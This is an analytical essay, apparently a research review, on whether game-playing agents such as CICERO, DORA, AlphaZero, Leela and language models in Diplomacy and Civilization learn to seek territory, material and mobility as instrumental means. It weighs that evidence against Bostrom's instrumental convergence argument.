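The best policy captures the center about 35% of the time, even though capturing lowers its expected score. It copies these captures from people, since a player without the penalty would never capture the center. The best policy captures 77% of the time when λ is 0.1, which is almost the human rate, and about 0.5% of the time when λ is 0.003.

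CICERO used this lowest value, 0.003, to choose its own final orders and picked the single best option, so in this position it would leave the center alone. Human habits had more influence on the predicted scores of 20% and 22%, because CICERO learned its value function from self-play under a similar penalty. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues kept the human anchor fixed throughout that training to hold the agents near human play. CICERO therefore estimates a center's value on the assumption that the players fighting over it behave somewhat like people.

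### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy has the control experiment that StarCraft II lacks. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play the version without messages ("no-press"), using no human games and no shaped reward. DORA started with randomly initialized networks and played against itself. On each turn, it compared a set of candidate orders for each player and looked for an equilibrium among them. It also tried small changes to promising candidates, such as new orders for a few neighboring units, and kept those that did better.

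DORA first learned a two-player version in which France plays Austria on the full map. Each player starts with three centers, most centers start unowned, and a player wins by reaching 18 or when the opponent resigns. Five strong human players, including the one ranked first in this version, played 26 counted games against DORA. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is the harder side.

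DORA learned to capture centers without human examples to copy. This rules out imitation, one of the skeptics' two explanations for the captures in Diplomacy. It doesn't rule out the other, that agents capture centers because they are rewarded for it, since DORA was rewarded for winning and a player wins by holding 18 centers.

The table shows the average score of one agent in seven-player games against six copies of another, where an equally strong agent would score 14.3%. Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained the DipNet network on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). SearchBot also learned from human games but looks one turn ahead.

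| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Bakhtin and colleagues did not report how many centers the agents held, but the scores allow a rough estimate. If six players share the rest of the board equally, a player with one center scores 0.5% and a player with two scores 2.3%. SearchBot's score of 1.1% therefore suggests that the DORA agents had taken a good deal of territory: either they had reduced SearchBot to one or two centers, or one or two of them had grown very large.

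DORA did much worse when it was the outsider, even against copies of DORA from a second training run. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to differing conventions. Two players who both want to attack a third have to agree on which unit moves and which supports it, because a support order has no effect unless it matches the move exactly. Players who have learned different conventions fail to help each other even when cooperation would benefit both.

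A similar effect appeared in an agent that began with networks trained on human games. It averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28.4% after 300,000. Further self-play had apparently moved it away from the conventions that SearchBot had learned from people. So in seven-player Diplomacy, human data seems to have taught agents how to cooperate with human-like players, though they could learn to take territory without it.

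### Looser and tighter ties to people

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus, the earlier Meta agent that plays without messages, with different ranges of penalty strength, λ. During training, each simulated player received one of two values. These were 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High and 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low, so some of the players in Diplodocus-Low's training games could ignore human habits almost completely. When choosing their own orders, both versions used 0.0001, except on the first turn, when they used 0.01 to make their openings more varied and human-like.

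Both versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, along with DORA and BRBot, an agent that had learned to do as well as possible against players that imitate humans. Each agent played 50 games, always against six people.

| Agent | Tie to human play | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Tighter penalty in training | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Looser penalty in training | 26% |
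| BRBot | None on its own moves, but imitators as opponents | 23% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

The standard errors are three or four points, so only DORA's result clearly differs from the others. DORA ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

The three experts who reviewed games from the tournament were harshest about DORA, which had no human examples, and did not find the agents closest to human play the greediest. One wrote that DORA had "a habit of attacking too many people at once", and another that it picked fights it could not win. One expert called Diplodocus-High's tactics "unadventurous" but thought Diplodocus-Low sometimes played too aggressively. The expert who had noticed Diplodocus-High sparing weak allies complained that Diplodocus-Low abandoned its own position for questionable adventures.

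These comments suggest that human habits restrained the agents' aggression. If the penalty had caused the aggression, loosening it should have made the agents milder. The evidence is thin, however, because each expert saw only seven games by each agent, and the one who noticed Diplodocus-High's restraint also saw it fight "the entire world" in some games. An agent that cannot coordinate with its neighbors may also look aggressive because its attempts to find allies fail.

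### Signs that a habit is not a copy

An observer who has only a finished agent can still look for two signs that it did more than copy human play. One is behavior that is rare or absent in the human records, and the other is behavior that became more common during self-play. The second sign is stronger evidence if training penalized departures from human play, because an agent is unlikely to keep accepting a penalty for behavior that gains it nothing.

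AlphaStar's ordinary workers and expansions show neither sign. Human players build both in nearly every game, so imitation is enough to explain them. Its surplus workers are a better candidate for behavior that imitation doesn't explain, because professionals seldom build them, although AlphaStar may have copied them from weaker players.

Researchers could check this directly in the replays that DeepMind released. The Nature version played on the public server at three stages, first when it had only been trained to imitate humans, then after 27 days of league training and finally after 44. Researchers could compare the number of workers at, say, the fifth minute of each game. A steady number would suggest that the agent copied it from human play, and a rising one that it learned to build more workers from winning and losing. The comparison would have to allow for the stronger opponents that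 the later agents faced.

In one Diplomacy game, Diplodocus-High, playing Austria, moved into Scandinavia, on the far side of the map, to collect the centers it needed to reach 18. One expert doubted that records of human games contained much like this. This is one person's impression of one game, but it suggests that the agent was looking for centers wherever it could get them and not just replaying familiar Austrian campaigns.

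CICERO finished with more centers than human players in the same role, which would be unexpected from a pure imitator. Skill alone could explain this, because a player whose attacks succeed more often ends up with more centers even if it attacks no more often. Attempted captures are therefore a better measure of how strongly an agent pursues territory than successful ones. A researcher could give CICERO and its imitation network the same positions and count the orders each directs at centers it does not own.

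Growth of a habit during self-play is also limited evidence, because the agent may have first picked up the habit from people before training strengthened it. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight only with ground units. Any clumsy first attempt to use aircraft makes it play worse, so it is unlikely to discover by trial and error that aircraft can be good. Learning from human games gets it past this obstacle. The same may be true of expansions, since a new base takes many resources to build and earns nothing at first.

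An agent could thus start expanding only because people do, then continue because it helps. This is a real weakness for claim (a), that a machine can learn to acquire resources without an evolved drive, because the idea came from evolved players. It matters less for Bostrom's argument, which is about whether resources are useful to an agent, not how the agent learned that they are.

### Language models with no training in the game

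General-purpose language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but their developers did not train them to win at Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets any such model play the game, including sending messages, by describing the board in words and listing the legal orders.

Many of these models mostly kept their units where they were, which suggests that learning from human writing is not enough to make a model attack readily. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, told its units to hold in 58.9% of its orders. The software also substituted a hold when a model failed to give a usable order, but only about 6 to 14% of orders in the benchmark games were invalid, too few to explain so many holds.

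Duffy and colleagues then rewrote the instructions three times to encourage attacks. The first rewrite cut the share of holds to 45.8%, the second to 40.8% and the third to 24.1%. The third made the model list the centers it would capture and told it that "your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". With those instructions, Devstral-Small, a similar model, captured nearly twice as many centers when playing France and won nine games out of ten instead of three.

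Capturing centers was clearly useful to these models, but they did too little of it until told to. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained little about Diplomacy strategy. The result counts against the idea that a machine absorbs a strong urge to conquer from human text. It also gives little support to instrumental convergence, since the models neglected an obvious means to a goal they had been given.

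The language models did not neglect territory entirely. In the Diplomacy benchmark, a model that survived to the last year without winning scored 25 plus its number of supply centers. Mistral-Small averaged 31.1, which would mean about six centers if it usually survived and rarely won, twice what France starts with. Models with better general ratings tended to score higher, and OpenAI's o3 led with 41.2, so passive play may have been partly due to weaker general ability.

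Promises may also have restrained the stronger models. When players could send messages, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than another strong model, Kimi-K2, a gap that could easily be chance. Without messages, its lead grew to 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory. The result is consistent with that explanation, but also with o3 being better at tactics than at negotiation.

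More recent models can stall too. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stayed at five centers for 13 phases in a row. It labeled its plan as defense but also attacked in several directions at once, and the attacks failed. COS-PLAY, the paper's own system, repeated one coordinated pair of naval orders and grew from four centers to six. The paper uses the game to illustrate COS-PLAY's advantages, and a one-center difference is small, but the game shows again that a low count can come from failed attacks as well as from restraint.

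Instructions can also add human influence. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a variant of Diplomacy set in China's Warring States period and played by seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy received a persona based on historical and philosophical texts of the kind that record how those states fought. If such an agent expands, the reasons could include its training text, its persona and the rule that a player wins by holding 14 of the 27 centers.

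### A language model rewarded for centers

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, that did receive a game reward. The model gained 1 point for each center it captured and lost 1 for each center it gave up, plus 0.2 for each center above its starting number. Unlike CICERO, it was not penalized for departing from its original behavior. It also earned 0.02 for each message it sent while units were moving, so 50 messages earned as much as the 1 point for a capture.

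As its play improved, the model increasingly wrote as an emperor, using royal titles and referring to Napoleon. Yan and colleagues measured this with a tool that identifies recurring themes in text and confirmed it by counting keywords. Knowing about the role-play raised volunteers' accuracy at telling late excerpts from early ones by 35 percentage points.

The model must have copied the emperor role from human writing, since the reward had nothing to do with emperors, yet the role became more common during reinforcement learning. Imperial talk is weak evidence of a drive to conquer, because the reward for centers would explain the captures even if the model had never mentioned Napoleon.

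The model also learned to send duplicate messages, which the reward encouraged. Late in training, it began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which were not rewarded. Yan and colleagues concluded that a rewarded habit can spread to similar unrewarded actions. A model trained to capture centers might likewise keep taking territory in a game where territory no longer counted, but they did not test this.

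## AlphaZero: giving up material in chess

AlphaZero had no human games to copy and no reward for holding pieces, so neither imitation nor a shaped reward can explain how it treated them. DORA, the Diplomacy agent trained from scratch, also learned without human games or a shaped reward, but holding centers is how a player wins Diplomacy. A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot stop, and can lose even when a queen ahead. If AlphaZero came to value *material*, the pieces a player has on the board, it must have learned from the results of its games that pieces help to win.

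Chess is a narrow test of acquisition, though. Both players start with all their pieces and gain new ones only when a pawn crosses the board and becomes a stronger piece, so a player can usually get ahead in material only by capturing more than they lose.

### Learning from results alone

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, which serves as its policy. The other is a value between −1 and 1, its estimate of the game's result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the network improved through self-play, starting from random settings:

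1. Before each move, AlphaZero searched ahead from the current position. The search favored moves that the policy rated as likely, that had led to positions with high values, or that it had seldom tried.
2. AlphaZero chose its move according to how often the search had visited each one.
3. At the end of the game, the program recorded the result as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
4. Training then adjusted the network so that its values came closer to the results and its policy closer to the choices made by the search. The updated network played the next games.

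The quantity that training reduced was

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of the search spent on each move, and p is the policy. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers (θ) small. None of the terms includes a count of pieces. If AlphaZero wins from a position that the network had valued at 0.2, the first term is 0.64, compared with 0.01 for a position valued at 0.9.

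AlphaZero's first games against itself were random. According to *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), a book on AlphaZero's chess, the program stopped endless games after a set number of moves and scored them as draws, so the network learned at first from the few games that happened to end in a win. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Like AlphaStar, it trained without discounting future rewards.

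A later version made a small exception to learning only from finished games. In 80% of its games, the program resigned for a player whose expected score fell to 5% or less, and used the network's evaluation in place of the result. It played the other 20% to the end, so results could still correct the network if it wrongly rated positions as hopeless.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. The version of Stockfish they used judged positions with a human-designed formula that included point values for the pieces.

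### What the pieces came to be worth

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered similar point values from AlphaZero's network by *regression*, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others. They took 100,000 positions from human games and predicted the network's value for each from nothing but the difference in piece counts:

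v̂ = tanh(w · d + b)

The list d holds the player's lead in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, w holds a weight for each type of piece, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The researchers repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in training.

Suppose b is zero, a pawn has a weight of 0.2, and a queen has a weight of 1.9, or 9.5 times as much. The predicted result is then 0.20 with a lead of one pawn, 0.96 with a lead of one queen, and 0.999 with a lead of two queens. The second queen adds only 0.04, so an agent that plays for the result gains almost nothing from more material once it is far ahead.

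After about 128,000 of the million training steps, the weights approached the values chess players commonly use: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, fitted the same kind of formula to the results of 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself. Setting a pawn at 1, they found similar values of 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

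McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value from six broader measures taken from Stockfish's formula. Material became useful first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and *mobility* (how freely a player's pieces can move compared with the opponent's) became useful from 32,000 steps onward. Material was therefore the main predictor of the network's value at first, and later one of several.

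Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, described a similar progression before he saw these measurements. He compared versions of AlphaZero by reading samples of 100 games between them. The version at 16,000 steps misjudged material and lost pieces in bad exchanges, while the version at 32,000 steps judged material well enough to exploit these mistakes. At 64,000 steps, AlphaZero made long-term sacrifices whose danger the earlier version underestimated. At 128,000 steps, it could sometimes accept such a sacrifice, defend successfully and win with the extra material.

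AlphaZero learned first to take pieces, then to give them up, then to tell when an offered piece was safe to keep. Each step helped it beat its previous version. The early steps are good evidence for claim (a), that a machine can learn to acquire resources without an evolved drive, because AlphaZero had no reward for material and no human examples.

### What the weights leave out

A weight for rooks measures how strongly the network associates an extra rook with winning. Training shaped the network's value to predict results, so the weight can't show whether AlphaZero wants rooks for any other reason. However, AlphaZero uses that prediction to choose its moves, so an error in it would act like a preference. If the network overrated rooks, AlphaZero would pursue them at the expense of better moves. Self-play would tend to correct this, but only in the kinds of positions that came up in its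 games.

Averages also hide the positions where extra material hurts. Suppose an extra knight raises the expected result by 0.4 in nine positions out of ten and lowers it by 0.3 in the tenth, where taking the knight exposes the king. A regression would give an average gain of about 0.33, which doesn't show that AlphaZero would refuse the knight one time in ten. The weights may also reflect other advantages that tend to accompany extra material, such as more active pieces.

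In *AlphaZero*, its announcement of the full match results, DeepMind wrote that the program seems to place less value on material, although its piece values are close to the usual ones. Both can be true because piece values compare one piece with another. AlphaZero could value a rook at about five pawns and still give less weight than other engines to being a rook behind when its attack is strong enough.

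*Probing* examines the activity inside a network rather than its outputs. McGrath and colleagues trained simple formulas to predict human concepts from the activity in each layer. In deeper layers, the formulas predicted the difference in piece counts more accurately, but Stockfish's more elaborate measure of material imbalance less accurately. The network may have used the information about imbalance and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple formula could not detect.

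McGrath and colleagues warned that probing shows correlation, not causation. A probe for a concept may be detecting something else that usually occurs with it, and researchers cannot easily change one concept in a chess position without changing others. So the probes show that AlphaZero's network contains information about material, but not how the network uses it.

### A rook for a knight

AlphaZero's play is more direct evidence. One of its best-known sacrifices comes from a 2017 game against Stockfish that Sadler and Regan call "Risky rooks". *Game changer* (Keene, 2019), a review of their book, gives all the moves.

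AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn in the opening and later let Stockfish take another. By move 45, Stockfish had put its queen in the corner beside its king. Stockfish was partly responsible for the queen's position, though Sadler's engines chose the same retreat after six hours of analysis. On move 46, Stockfish moved its knight to the center, where it attacked AlphaZero's bishop. AlphaZero captured the knight with a rook and let a pawn take the rook. The table uses conventional piece values and leaves out the kings.

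| Point in the game | AlphaZero | Stockfish | AlphaZero's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sacrifice | Queen, 2 rooks, bishop, 4 pawns (26) | Queen, 2 rooks, knight, 6 pawns (28) | −2 |
| After the sacrifice, move 47 | Queen, rook, bishop, 4 pawns (21) | Queen, 2 rooks, 6 pawns (25) | −4 |
| Ten moves later | Queen, bishop, 4 pawns (16) | 2 rooks, 4 pawns (14) | +2 |

The sacrifice increased AlphaZero's material deficit from 1.7 pawns to 4.3, using the piece values from its own self-play games. According to Keene, AlphaZero made the sacrifice because the knight was Stockfish's only useful active piece.

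AlphaZero then moved its queen toward Stockfish's king and placed its remaining rook directly in front of the pawns sheltering the king. Before the sacrifice, Stockfish's queen could move to seven squares along a diagonal that crossed the whole board. Three moves after the sacrifice, it could only take the rook, which AlphaZero's queen protected, or move to a square where a pawn would capture it. Stockfish's king could not move.

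By giving up material, AlphaZero cut Stockfish's total number of legal moves by about two-fifths and kept nearly all its own. Just before the sacrifice, AlphaZero would have had 45 legal moves if it had been its turn, and Stockfish 34. Three moves later, the numbers were 42 and 20.

AlphaZero then advanced a pawn to protect the rook, which freed its queen to capture a pawn on the other side of the board. Stockfish gave up its trapped queen for the rook and resigned three moves later.

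AlphaZero made a smaller sacrifice of the same kind in a game that Sadler and Regan call "Endgame class". It gave up an advanced pawn that Sadler had considered one of its strongest assets. Stockfish's knight had to go to the edge of the board to take the pawn, and AlphaZero meanwhile pushed pawns on the other side, shutting in Stockfish's king and a bishop. AlphaZero won after another of its pawns became unstoppable.

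Such games are not a reliable guide to how often AlphaZero sacrifices material. Silver and colleagues reported sacrifices for long-term advantage in "several" of the 20 games they published from the matches, and Sadler and Regan chose games that illustrated their themes. A fair count would cover all 1,000 games, most of them draws, and compare AlphaZero's sacrifices with Stockfish's.

### Material as a means

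AlphaZero exchanged a rook for a knight when it was already behind because its search estimated that doing so would lead to a better result. An agent with a fixed drive to hoard pieces would not have done this willingly, but an agent should be willing to if pieces have only instrumental value. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan that it is "not so tied to keeping the material balance" because it maximizes its expected score.

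However, a sacrifice is weak evidence against hoarding if the player later wins the material back. AlphaZero was four points behind in material after giving up the rook and two points ahead ten moves later, so an agent that wanted the most material by the end of the game might have made the same move. DeepMind similarly described AlphaZero's early sacrifices as giving up material for gains that it would recoup only in the long run.

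Experiments that change the rules of chess provide better evidence. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants and estimated piece values for each. In Torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares on any move, not just their first. In Pawn-sideways chess, pawns can move one square sideways in addition to their normal moves.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
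| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The piece values are measured in pawns, so they fall mainly because the pawns have become stronger. Tomašev and colleagues reviewed the Pawn-sideways games and saw AlphaZero frequently exchange a knight or bishop for two pawns, which would usually be a bad trade in ordinary chess. AlphaZero had the same reward in both games, but what it would trade for a knight depended on what a knight could do in each. The piece values are estimated from game results, not from the network's own values, so the exchanges are more direct evidence that AlphaZero's judgment had changed.

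Another variant, Self-capture chess, lets players take their own pieces. AlphaZero did this in 52.5% of its games, usually to remove a pawn that was in the way. About 1% of the pieces it captured this way were queens, or at least 50 queens in 10,000 games. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most of these captures were unnecessary and happened in positions AlphaZero was already winning.

This is hard to reconcile with a goal of keeping material, even in the long run, because AlphaZero gave away its strongest piece and gained nothing by it. It makes sense if the agent's only objective is the result of the game. As in the example of the second queen, an extra queen adds almost nothing to a position that is already won, and with no discount, a quick win was worth no more than a slow one. These games also count against claim (c), that agents acquire more than the task needs, at least for material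 in chess.

### Taking away the opponent's moves

AlphaZero may still have pursued a different resource, the activity and mobility of its pieces. In DeepMind's announcement, Sadler described its style as maximizing these for its own pieces and minimizing them for its opponent's. *Game Changer* has a section on games in which AlphaZero sacrificed material or used other means to make the opposing pieces passive.

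Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve many different goals. Mobility is closer to this than material is, because a player with many good moves can respond to many different situations. A player whose queen is trapped in a corner has lost power in this sense, even though the queen still counts for nine points. On this reading, AlphaZero gave up pieces to gain control over what its opponent could do, and Bostrom and Omohundro would have expected something like this.

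The rules of chess partly explain this behavior. Checkmate requires that the attacked king have no safe move, so restricting the opponent is already close to the goal of the game. In "Risky rooks", Stockfish's blocked queen and king could not help its other pieces, which is reason enough to block them.

AlphaZero's search method may also encourage giving up material. Stockfish judges a position by the best line it can find for both sides, while AlphaZero averages the values of all the positions its search has visited. Suppose an opponent has one good reply, which leaves AlphaZero with an expected score of 50%, and one bad reply, which leaves it with 90%. Stockfish's method would give 50%. If AlphaZero has spent 80% of its search on the good reply and 20% on the bad one, its average is 58%.

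AlphaZero's search could therefore somewhat overrate positions in which the opponent has few good replies. Sadler and Regan believe that averaging is one reason its style differs from that of traditional engines, though they don't connect it with restricting the opponent. The effect should shrink with longer searches, which concentrate on the best reply. Comparing the moves AlphaZero chooses after short and long searches would show how much of its tendency to restrict the opponent comes from averaging.

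### Sacrifices that the network finds and drops

Research on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine trained by AlphaZero's method, suggests that how readily an engine sacrifices material depends heavily on search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela's policy network without search, using chess puzzles that have one clearly best line of play. For each of the network's 15 layers, they worked out which move it would have chosen if its computation had stopped there.

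In many puzzles, the right move was the top choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved. In 68.3% of a separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

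In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. The late layers seem to favor safe moves, overriding solutions that the network has already found.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by changing the network's internal activity so it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In the general set, it solved 519 more puzzles than before but failed 129 it had previously solved, so caution was often the right policy.

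Leela was rewarded only for results, yet part of its network still favored safe moves when they were not the best ones. This resembles Thorstad's example of the agent that kept collecting keys. But this preference did not determine the full engine's play. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training, the search spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move.

Sandmann and colleagues found the strongest effects for king safety and threats, so the habit concerns danger more than material. A quiet move can be safe without saving any pieces. Their result still means that the same engine can look cautious or bold depending on how long it searches. A researcher studying such an engine's preferences should therefore test the policy, the value estimate and the full search separately.

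### Options or whatever wins

AlphaZero could have learned to value having options and denying them to others for its own sake, or it could prefer mobility only as long as it helps to win. Researchers cannot tell which from most games, because mobility usually does help. They would need positions where more mobility leads to a worse result.

*Stalemate* provides such positions. It occurs when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. In ordinary chess it is a draw, so a winning player who stalemates the opponent gives up the win. An agent that valued restriction for its own sake should sometimes do this, while one that valued only the result should avoid it by leaving the opponent a move.

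Conversely, a losing player can sometimes draw by stalemate, giving away its last mobile pieces until it has no legal move. An agent that valued its own options would resist this, while one that valued the result would do it for the half point. Researchers could set up both kinds of position and count the choices made by AlphaZero, or by Leela, whose code and networks are public.

Tomašev and colleagues tested a variant in which stalemate counts as a win. AlphaZero won 37.2% of its decisive games by stalemate, often when it could have given checkmate instead. Both endings earned the same reward, so AlphaZero may simply have been indifferent between them. A slight preference for taking away the opponent's moves would look the same, so these games can't show which explanation is right.

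The discarded queens are more informative because a queen can have up to 27 moves, more than any other piece, so an agent that valued its own options for their own sake should have kept it. AlphaZero's willingness to capture its own queen in won positions suggests that it valued mobility, like material, only while the result was in doubt. This evidence covers only AlphaZero's own options, not whether it kept restricting an opponent's options once the game was won.

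The rule variants allow another test. Tomašev and colleagues estimated only piece values, but a researcher could add mobility to the regression and see whether its weight changes with the rules, as a knight's does. If the weight rose and fell with mobility's usefulness, that would suggest the agent values whatever helps it win. These tests all keep winning as the goal, however. A more demanding test would change the goal, as when a chess engine is altered to advance its king.

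## Agents given a goal other than conquest or wealth

To test whether an agent would seek pieces or territory when its goal isn't to win, a researcher has to keep the same game and change the goal. If agents with unrelated goals still gather resources and take territory on the same map, the behavior can't be explained as part of winning.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* mentions an example from Atari video games. Avoiding death helps both an agent trying to finish a game and one rewarded only for curiosity, meaning for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. Death hinders the curious agent because it usually sends the player back to a part of the game the agent already knows. The example does not cover gathering resources.

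### A hundred dollars for an example

A user of an online forum offered $100 for the first example of instrumental convergence that was surprising, natural and reproducible. The user had proposed a definition of corrigibility, roughly a machine's willingness to let people correct it, but had no real case to test it on. An example counted as natural only if nobody had built it to demonstrate convergence, which excluded toy worlds written to win the prize. The user also wanted cases where the agent could have reached its goal properly without taking over. World conquest in Civilization IV did not qualify, though others disputed what should count.

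Hastings Greer won with a version of the chess engine Stockfish that Greer had altered about eight years earlier as a joke. Stockfish's formula for judging positions then gave values to such things as keeping bishops and connecting rooks, and Greer changed it to reward each step the king took up the board. The plan was to produce fake games that made the Bongcloud look strong. (The Bongcloud is a joke opening in which a player brings the king out on the second move.)

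The engine moved its king forward at once when its search was shallow, but with a deep search it mostly attacked the other player and advanced the king only late in the game. Greer concluded that it was attacking to make the king's advance safe. The engine no longer seemed to value material except for its queen, which Greer guessed was powerful enough to help the king keep advancing.

### Why a deeper search attacks first

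An invented chess position shows how this can happen. The engine plays White, and its score is the number of rows its king has advanced. It gets nothing for capturing a rook. Its king stands on the first row and a black rook guards the third, so the king can advance only one row. A white bishop can take the rook immediately. If White does anything else, Black can move the rook to another square on the third row, where White can't reach it.

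| White moves searched | Score if the king steps first | Score if the bishop takes the rook first | Engine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Step |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Take the rook |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Take the rook |

Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent will find the reply that is worst for White. If the king steps first, Black saves the rook, and the king is stuck after one step. If Black wasted a turn instead, White could take the rook and have its king two rows up after three moves. Taking the rook first uses one move, after which the king can advance one row every turn.

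The engine has the same goal at every search depth, and its score doesn't reward captures or winning. It takes the rook only when it searches deep enough to find that the capture helps it reach that goal.

### Was it still trying to win?

Unlike the engine in this example, Greer's still scored checkmate as infinitely good, because Stockfish handles checkmate in a separate part of its code that Greer had not changed. If it found a forced mate, it would choose that over any number of king steps. A deeper search finds more forced mates and more ways for an exposed king to be mated. An engine that still scored checkmate this way would therefore also tend to attack more and keep its king at home as its search deepened.

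This is the most serious problem with the example, because the experiment was supposed to remove winning as a goal. Another participant asked whether Stockfish's remaining values for bishops and attacking lines might outweigh the king's steps in a deep search. Greer, working from memory, believed the altered formula counted only the king's advance.

The engine also searches as if its opponent had the opposite goal and would do everything possible to hold the king back. An ordinary chess player wants to win and might let the king move into the open. Some of the engine's attacks may therefore have been precautions against moves that an ordinary player would not have made.

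The evidence consists of Greer's recollection, one sample game and a bot that anyone can play online. Greer gave no count of captures or king moves at different depths, although the code is public, so somebody could produce one. The engine does not learn, so it can't support claim (a), that a machine can learn to acquire resources without an evolved drive, but it is still relevant to Bostrom's argument.

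One participant proposed removing the special score for checkmate, and Greer agreed that this was the right next step. Checkmate would then matter only because it ends the game, which stops the king's walk. The engine should still avoid being checkmated, but it should also avoid checkmating its opponent until its own king has reached the far side of the board. Until then, it would have good reason to capture any piece that could get in the king's way. An engine that captured its opponent's pieces but then did not checkmate would be much better evidence than the original.

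For the repair to work, a step should count only when the king reaches a row for the first time, which limits the total to seven. If every forward move counted, the engine could increase the total forever by building a fortress and shuffling its king back and forth inside it.

### Civilization without conquest

In the Civilization games, players found cities, develop technologies and compete over thousands of years of imagined history. In Civilization V, a player can win by domination, which means controlling every rival's original capital or making its owner a vassal. A player can also win by launching a spaceship, spreading culture or being elected world leader. If nobody does any of these before the last turn, the player with the highest score wins.

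An agent that aims for the spaceship is still trying to win, so its goal has only partly changed. But its success is no longer defined by conquest, as it always is in Diplomacy.

*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) let language models direct one player in a four-player game. The model chose a route to victory, technologies, policies and broad priorities, while a program from Vox Populi, a fan-made overhaul of the game, moved the units and ran the cities. Of the study's 2,327 games, 983 used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 425 used the Chinese model GLM-4.6. In the other 919, the Vox Populi program made all the decisions.

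The models won about as often as the program but favored different routes. The table shows how much more or less of the game they spent on each route than the program did, in percentage points.

| Route | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | +44.2 | +11.5 |
| Culture | −3.6 | +15.6 |
| Diplomacy | −16.2 | −11.9 |
| Science | −24.5 | −15.2 |

GPT-OSS-120B appeared to favor conquest in this study, and domination also made up a larger share of its victories. But the preference did not carry over to a later study. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 307 games with eight players each and seven language models. When GPT-OSS-120B worked from game summaries written by separate calls to the same model, it spent 51.7% of its time pursuing diplomatic victory, the most of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent between 65% and 78% of its time on science, depending on whether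 it received such summaries. The number of players and the controls also differed between the two studies, so it is hard to say why GPT-OSS-120B shifted away from conquest.

Neither study reports how much land or gold players gathered on each route, or how many wars they fought. *Vox Deorum* does print one full turn, in which a model playing Poland is pursuing culture. On turn 12, with a single city, the model keeps an "early expansion" policy that favors building settlers, and it has chosen mining as its next technology partly to build settlers faster. We would expect this from Bostrom's argument, but it is only one turn, and the model picked the policy from a menu that recommended it whenever good land was available.

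The 2026 study offers indirect evidence that land is useful. Chen and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the winner from the state of the game on each turn. The table shows how the prediction changes when one measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, and the others stay the same.

| Measure | Effect on the odds of winning |
|---|---|
| Share of all cities | Multiplied by 1.37 |
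| Share of military strength | Multiplied by 1.16 |
| Number of current wars | Multiplied by 0.84 |
| Technologies behind the leader | Multiplied by 0.50 |

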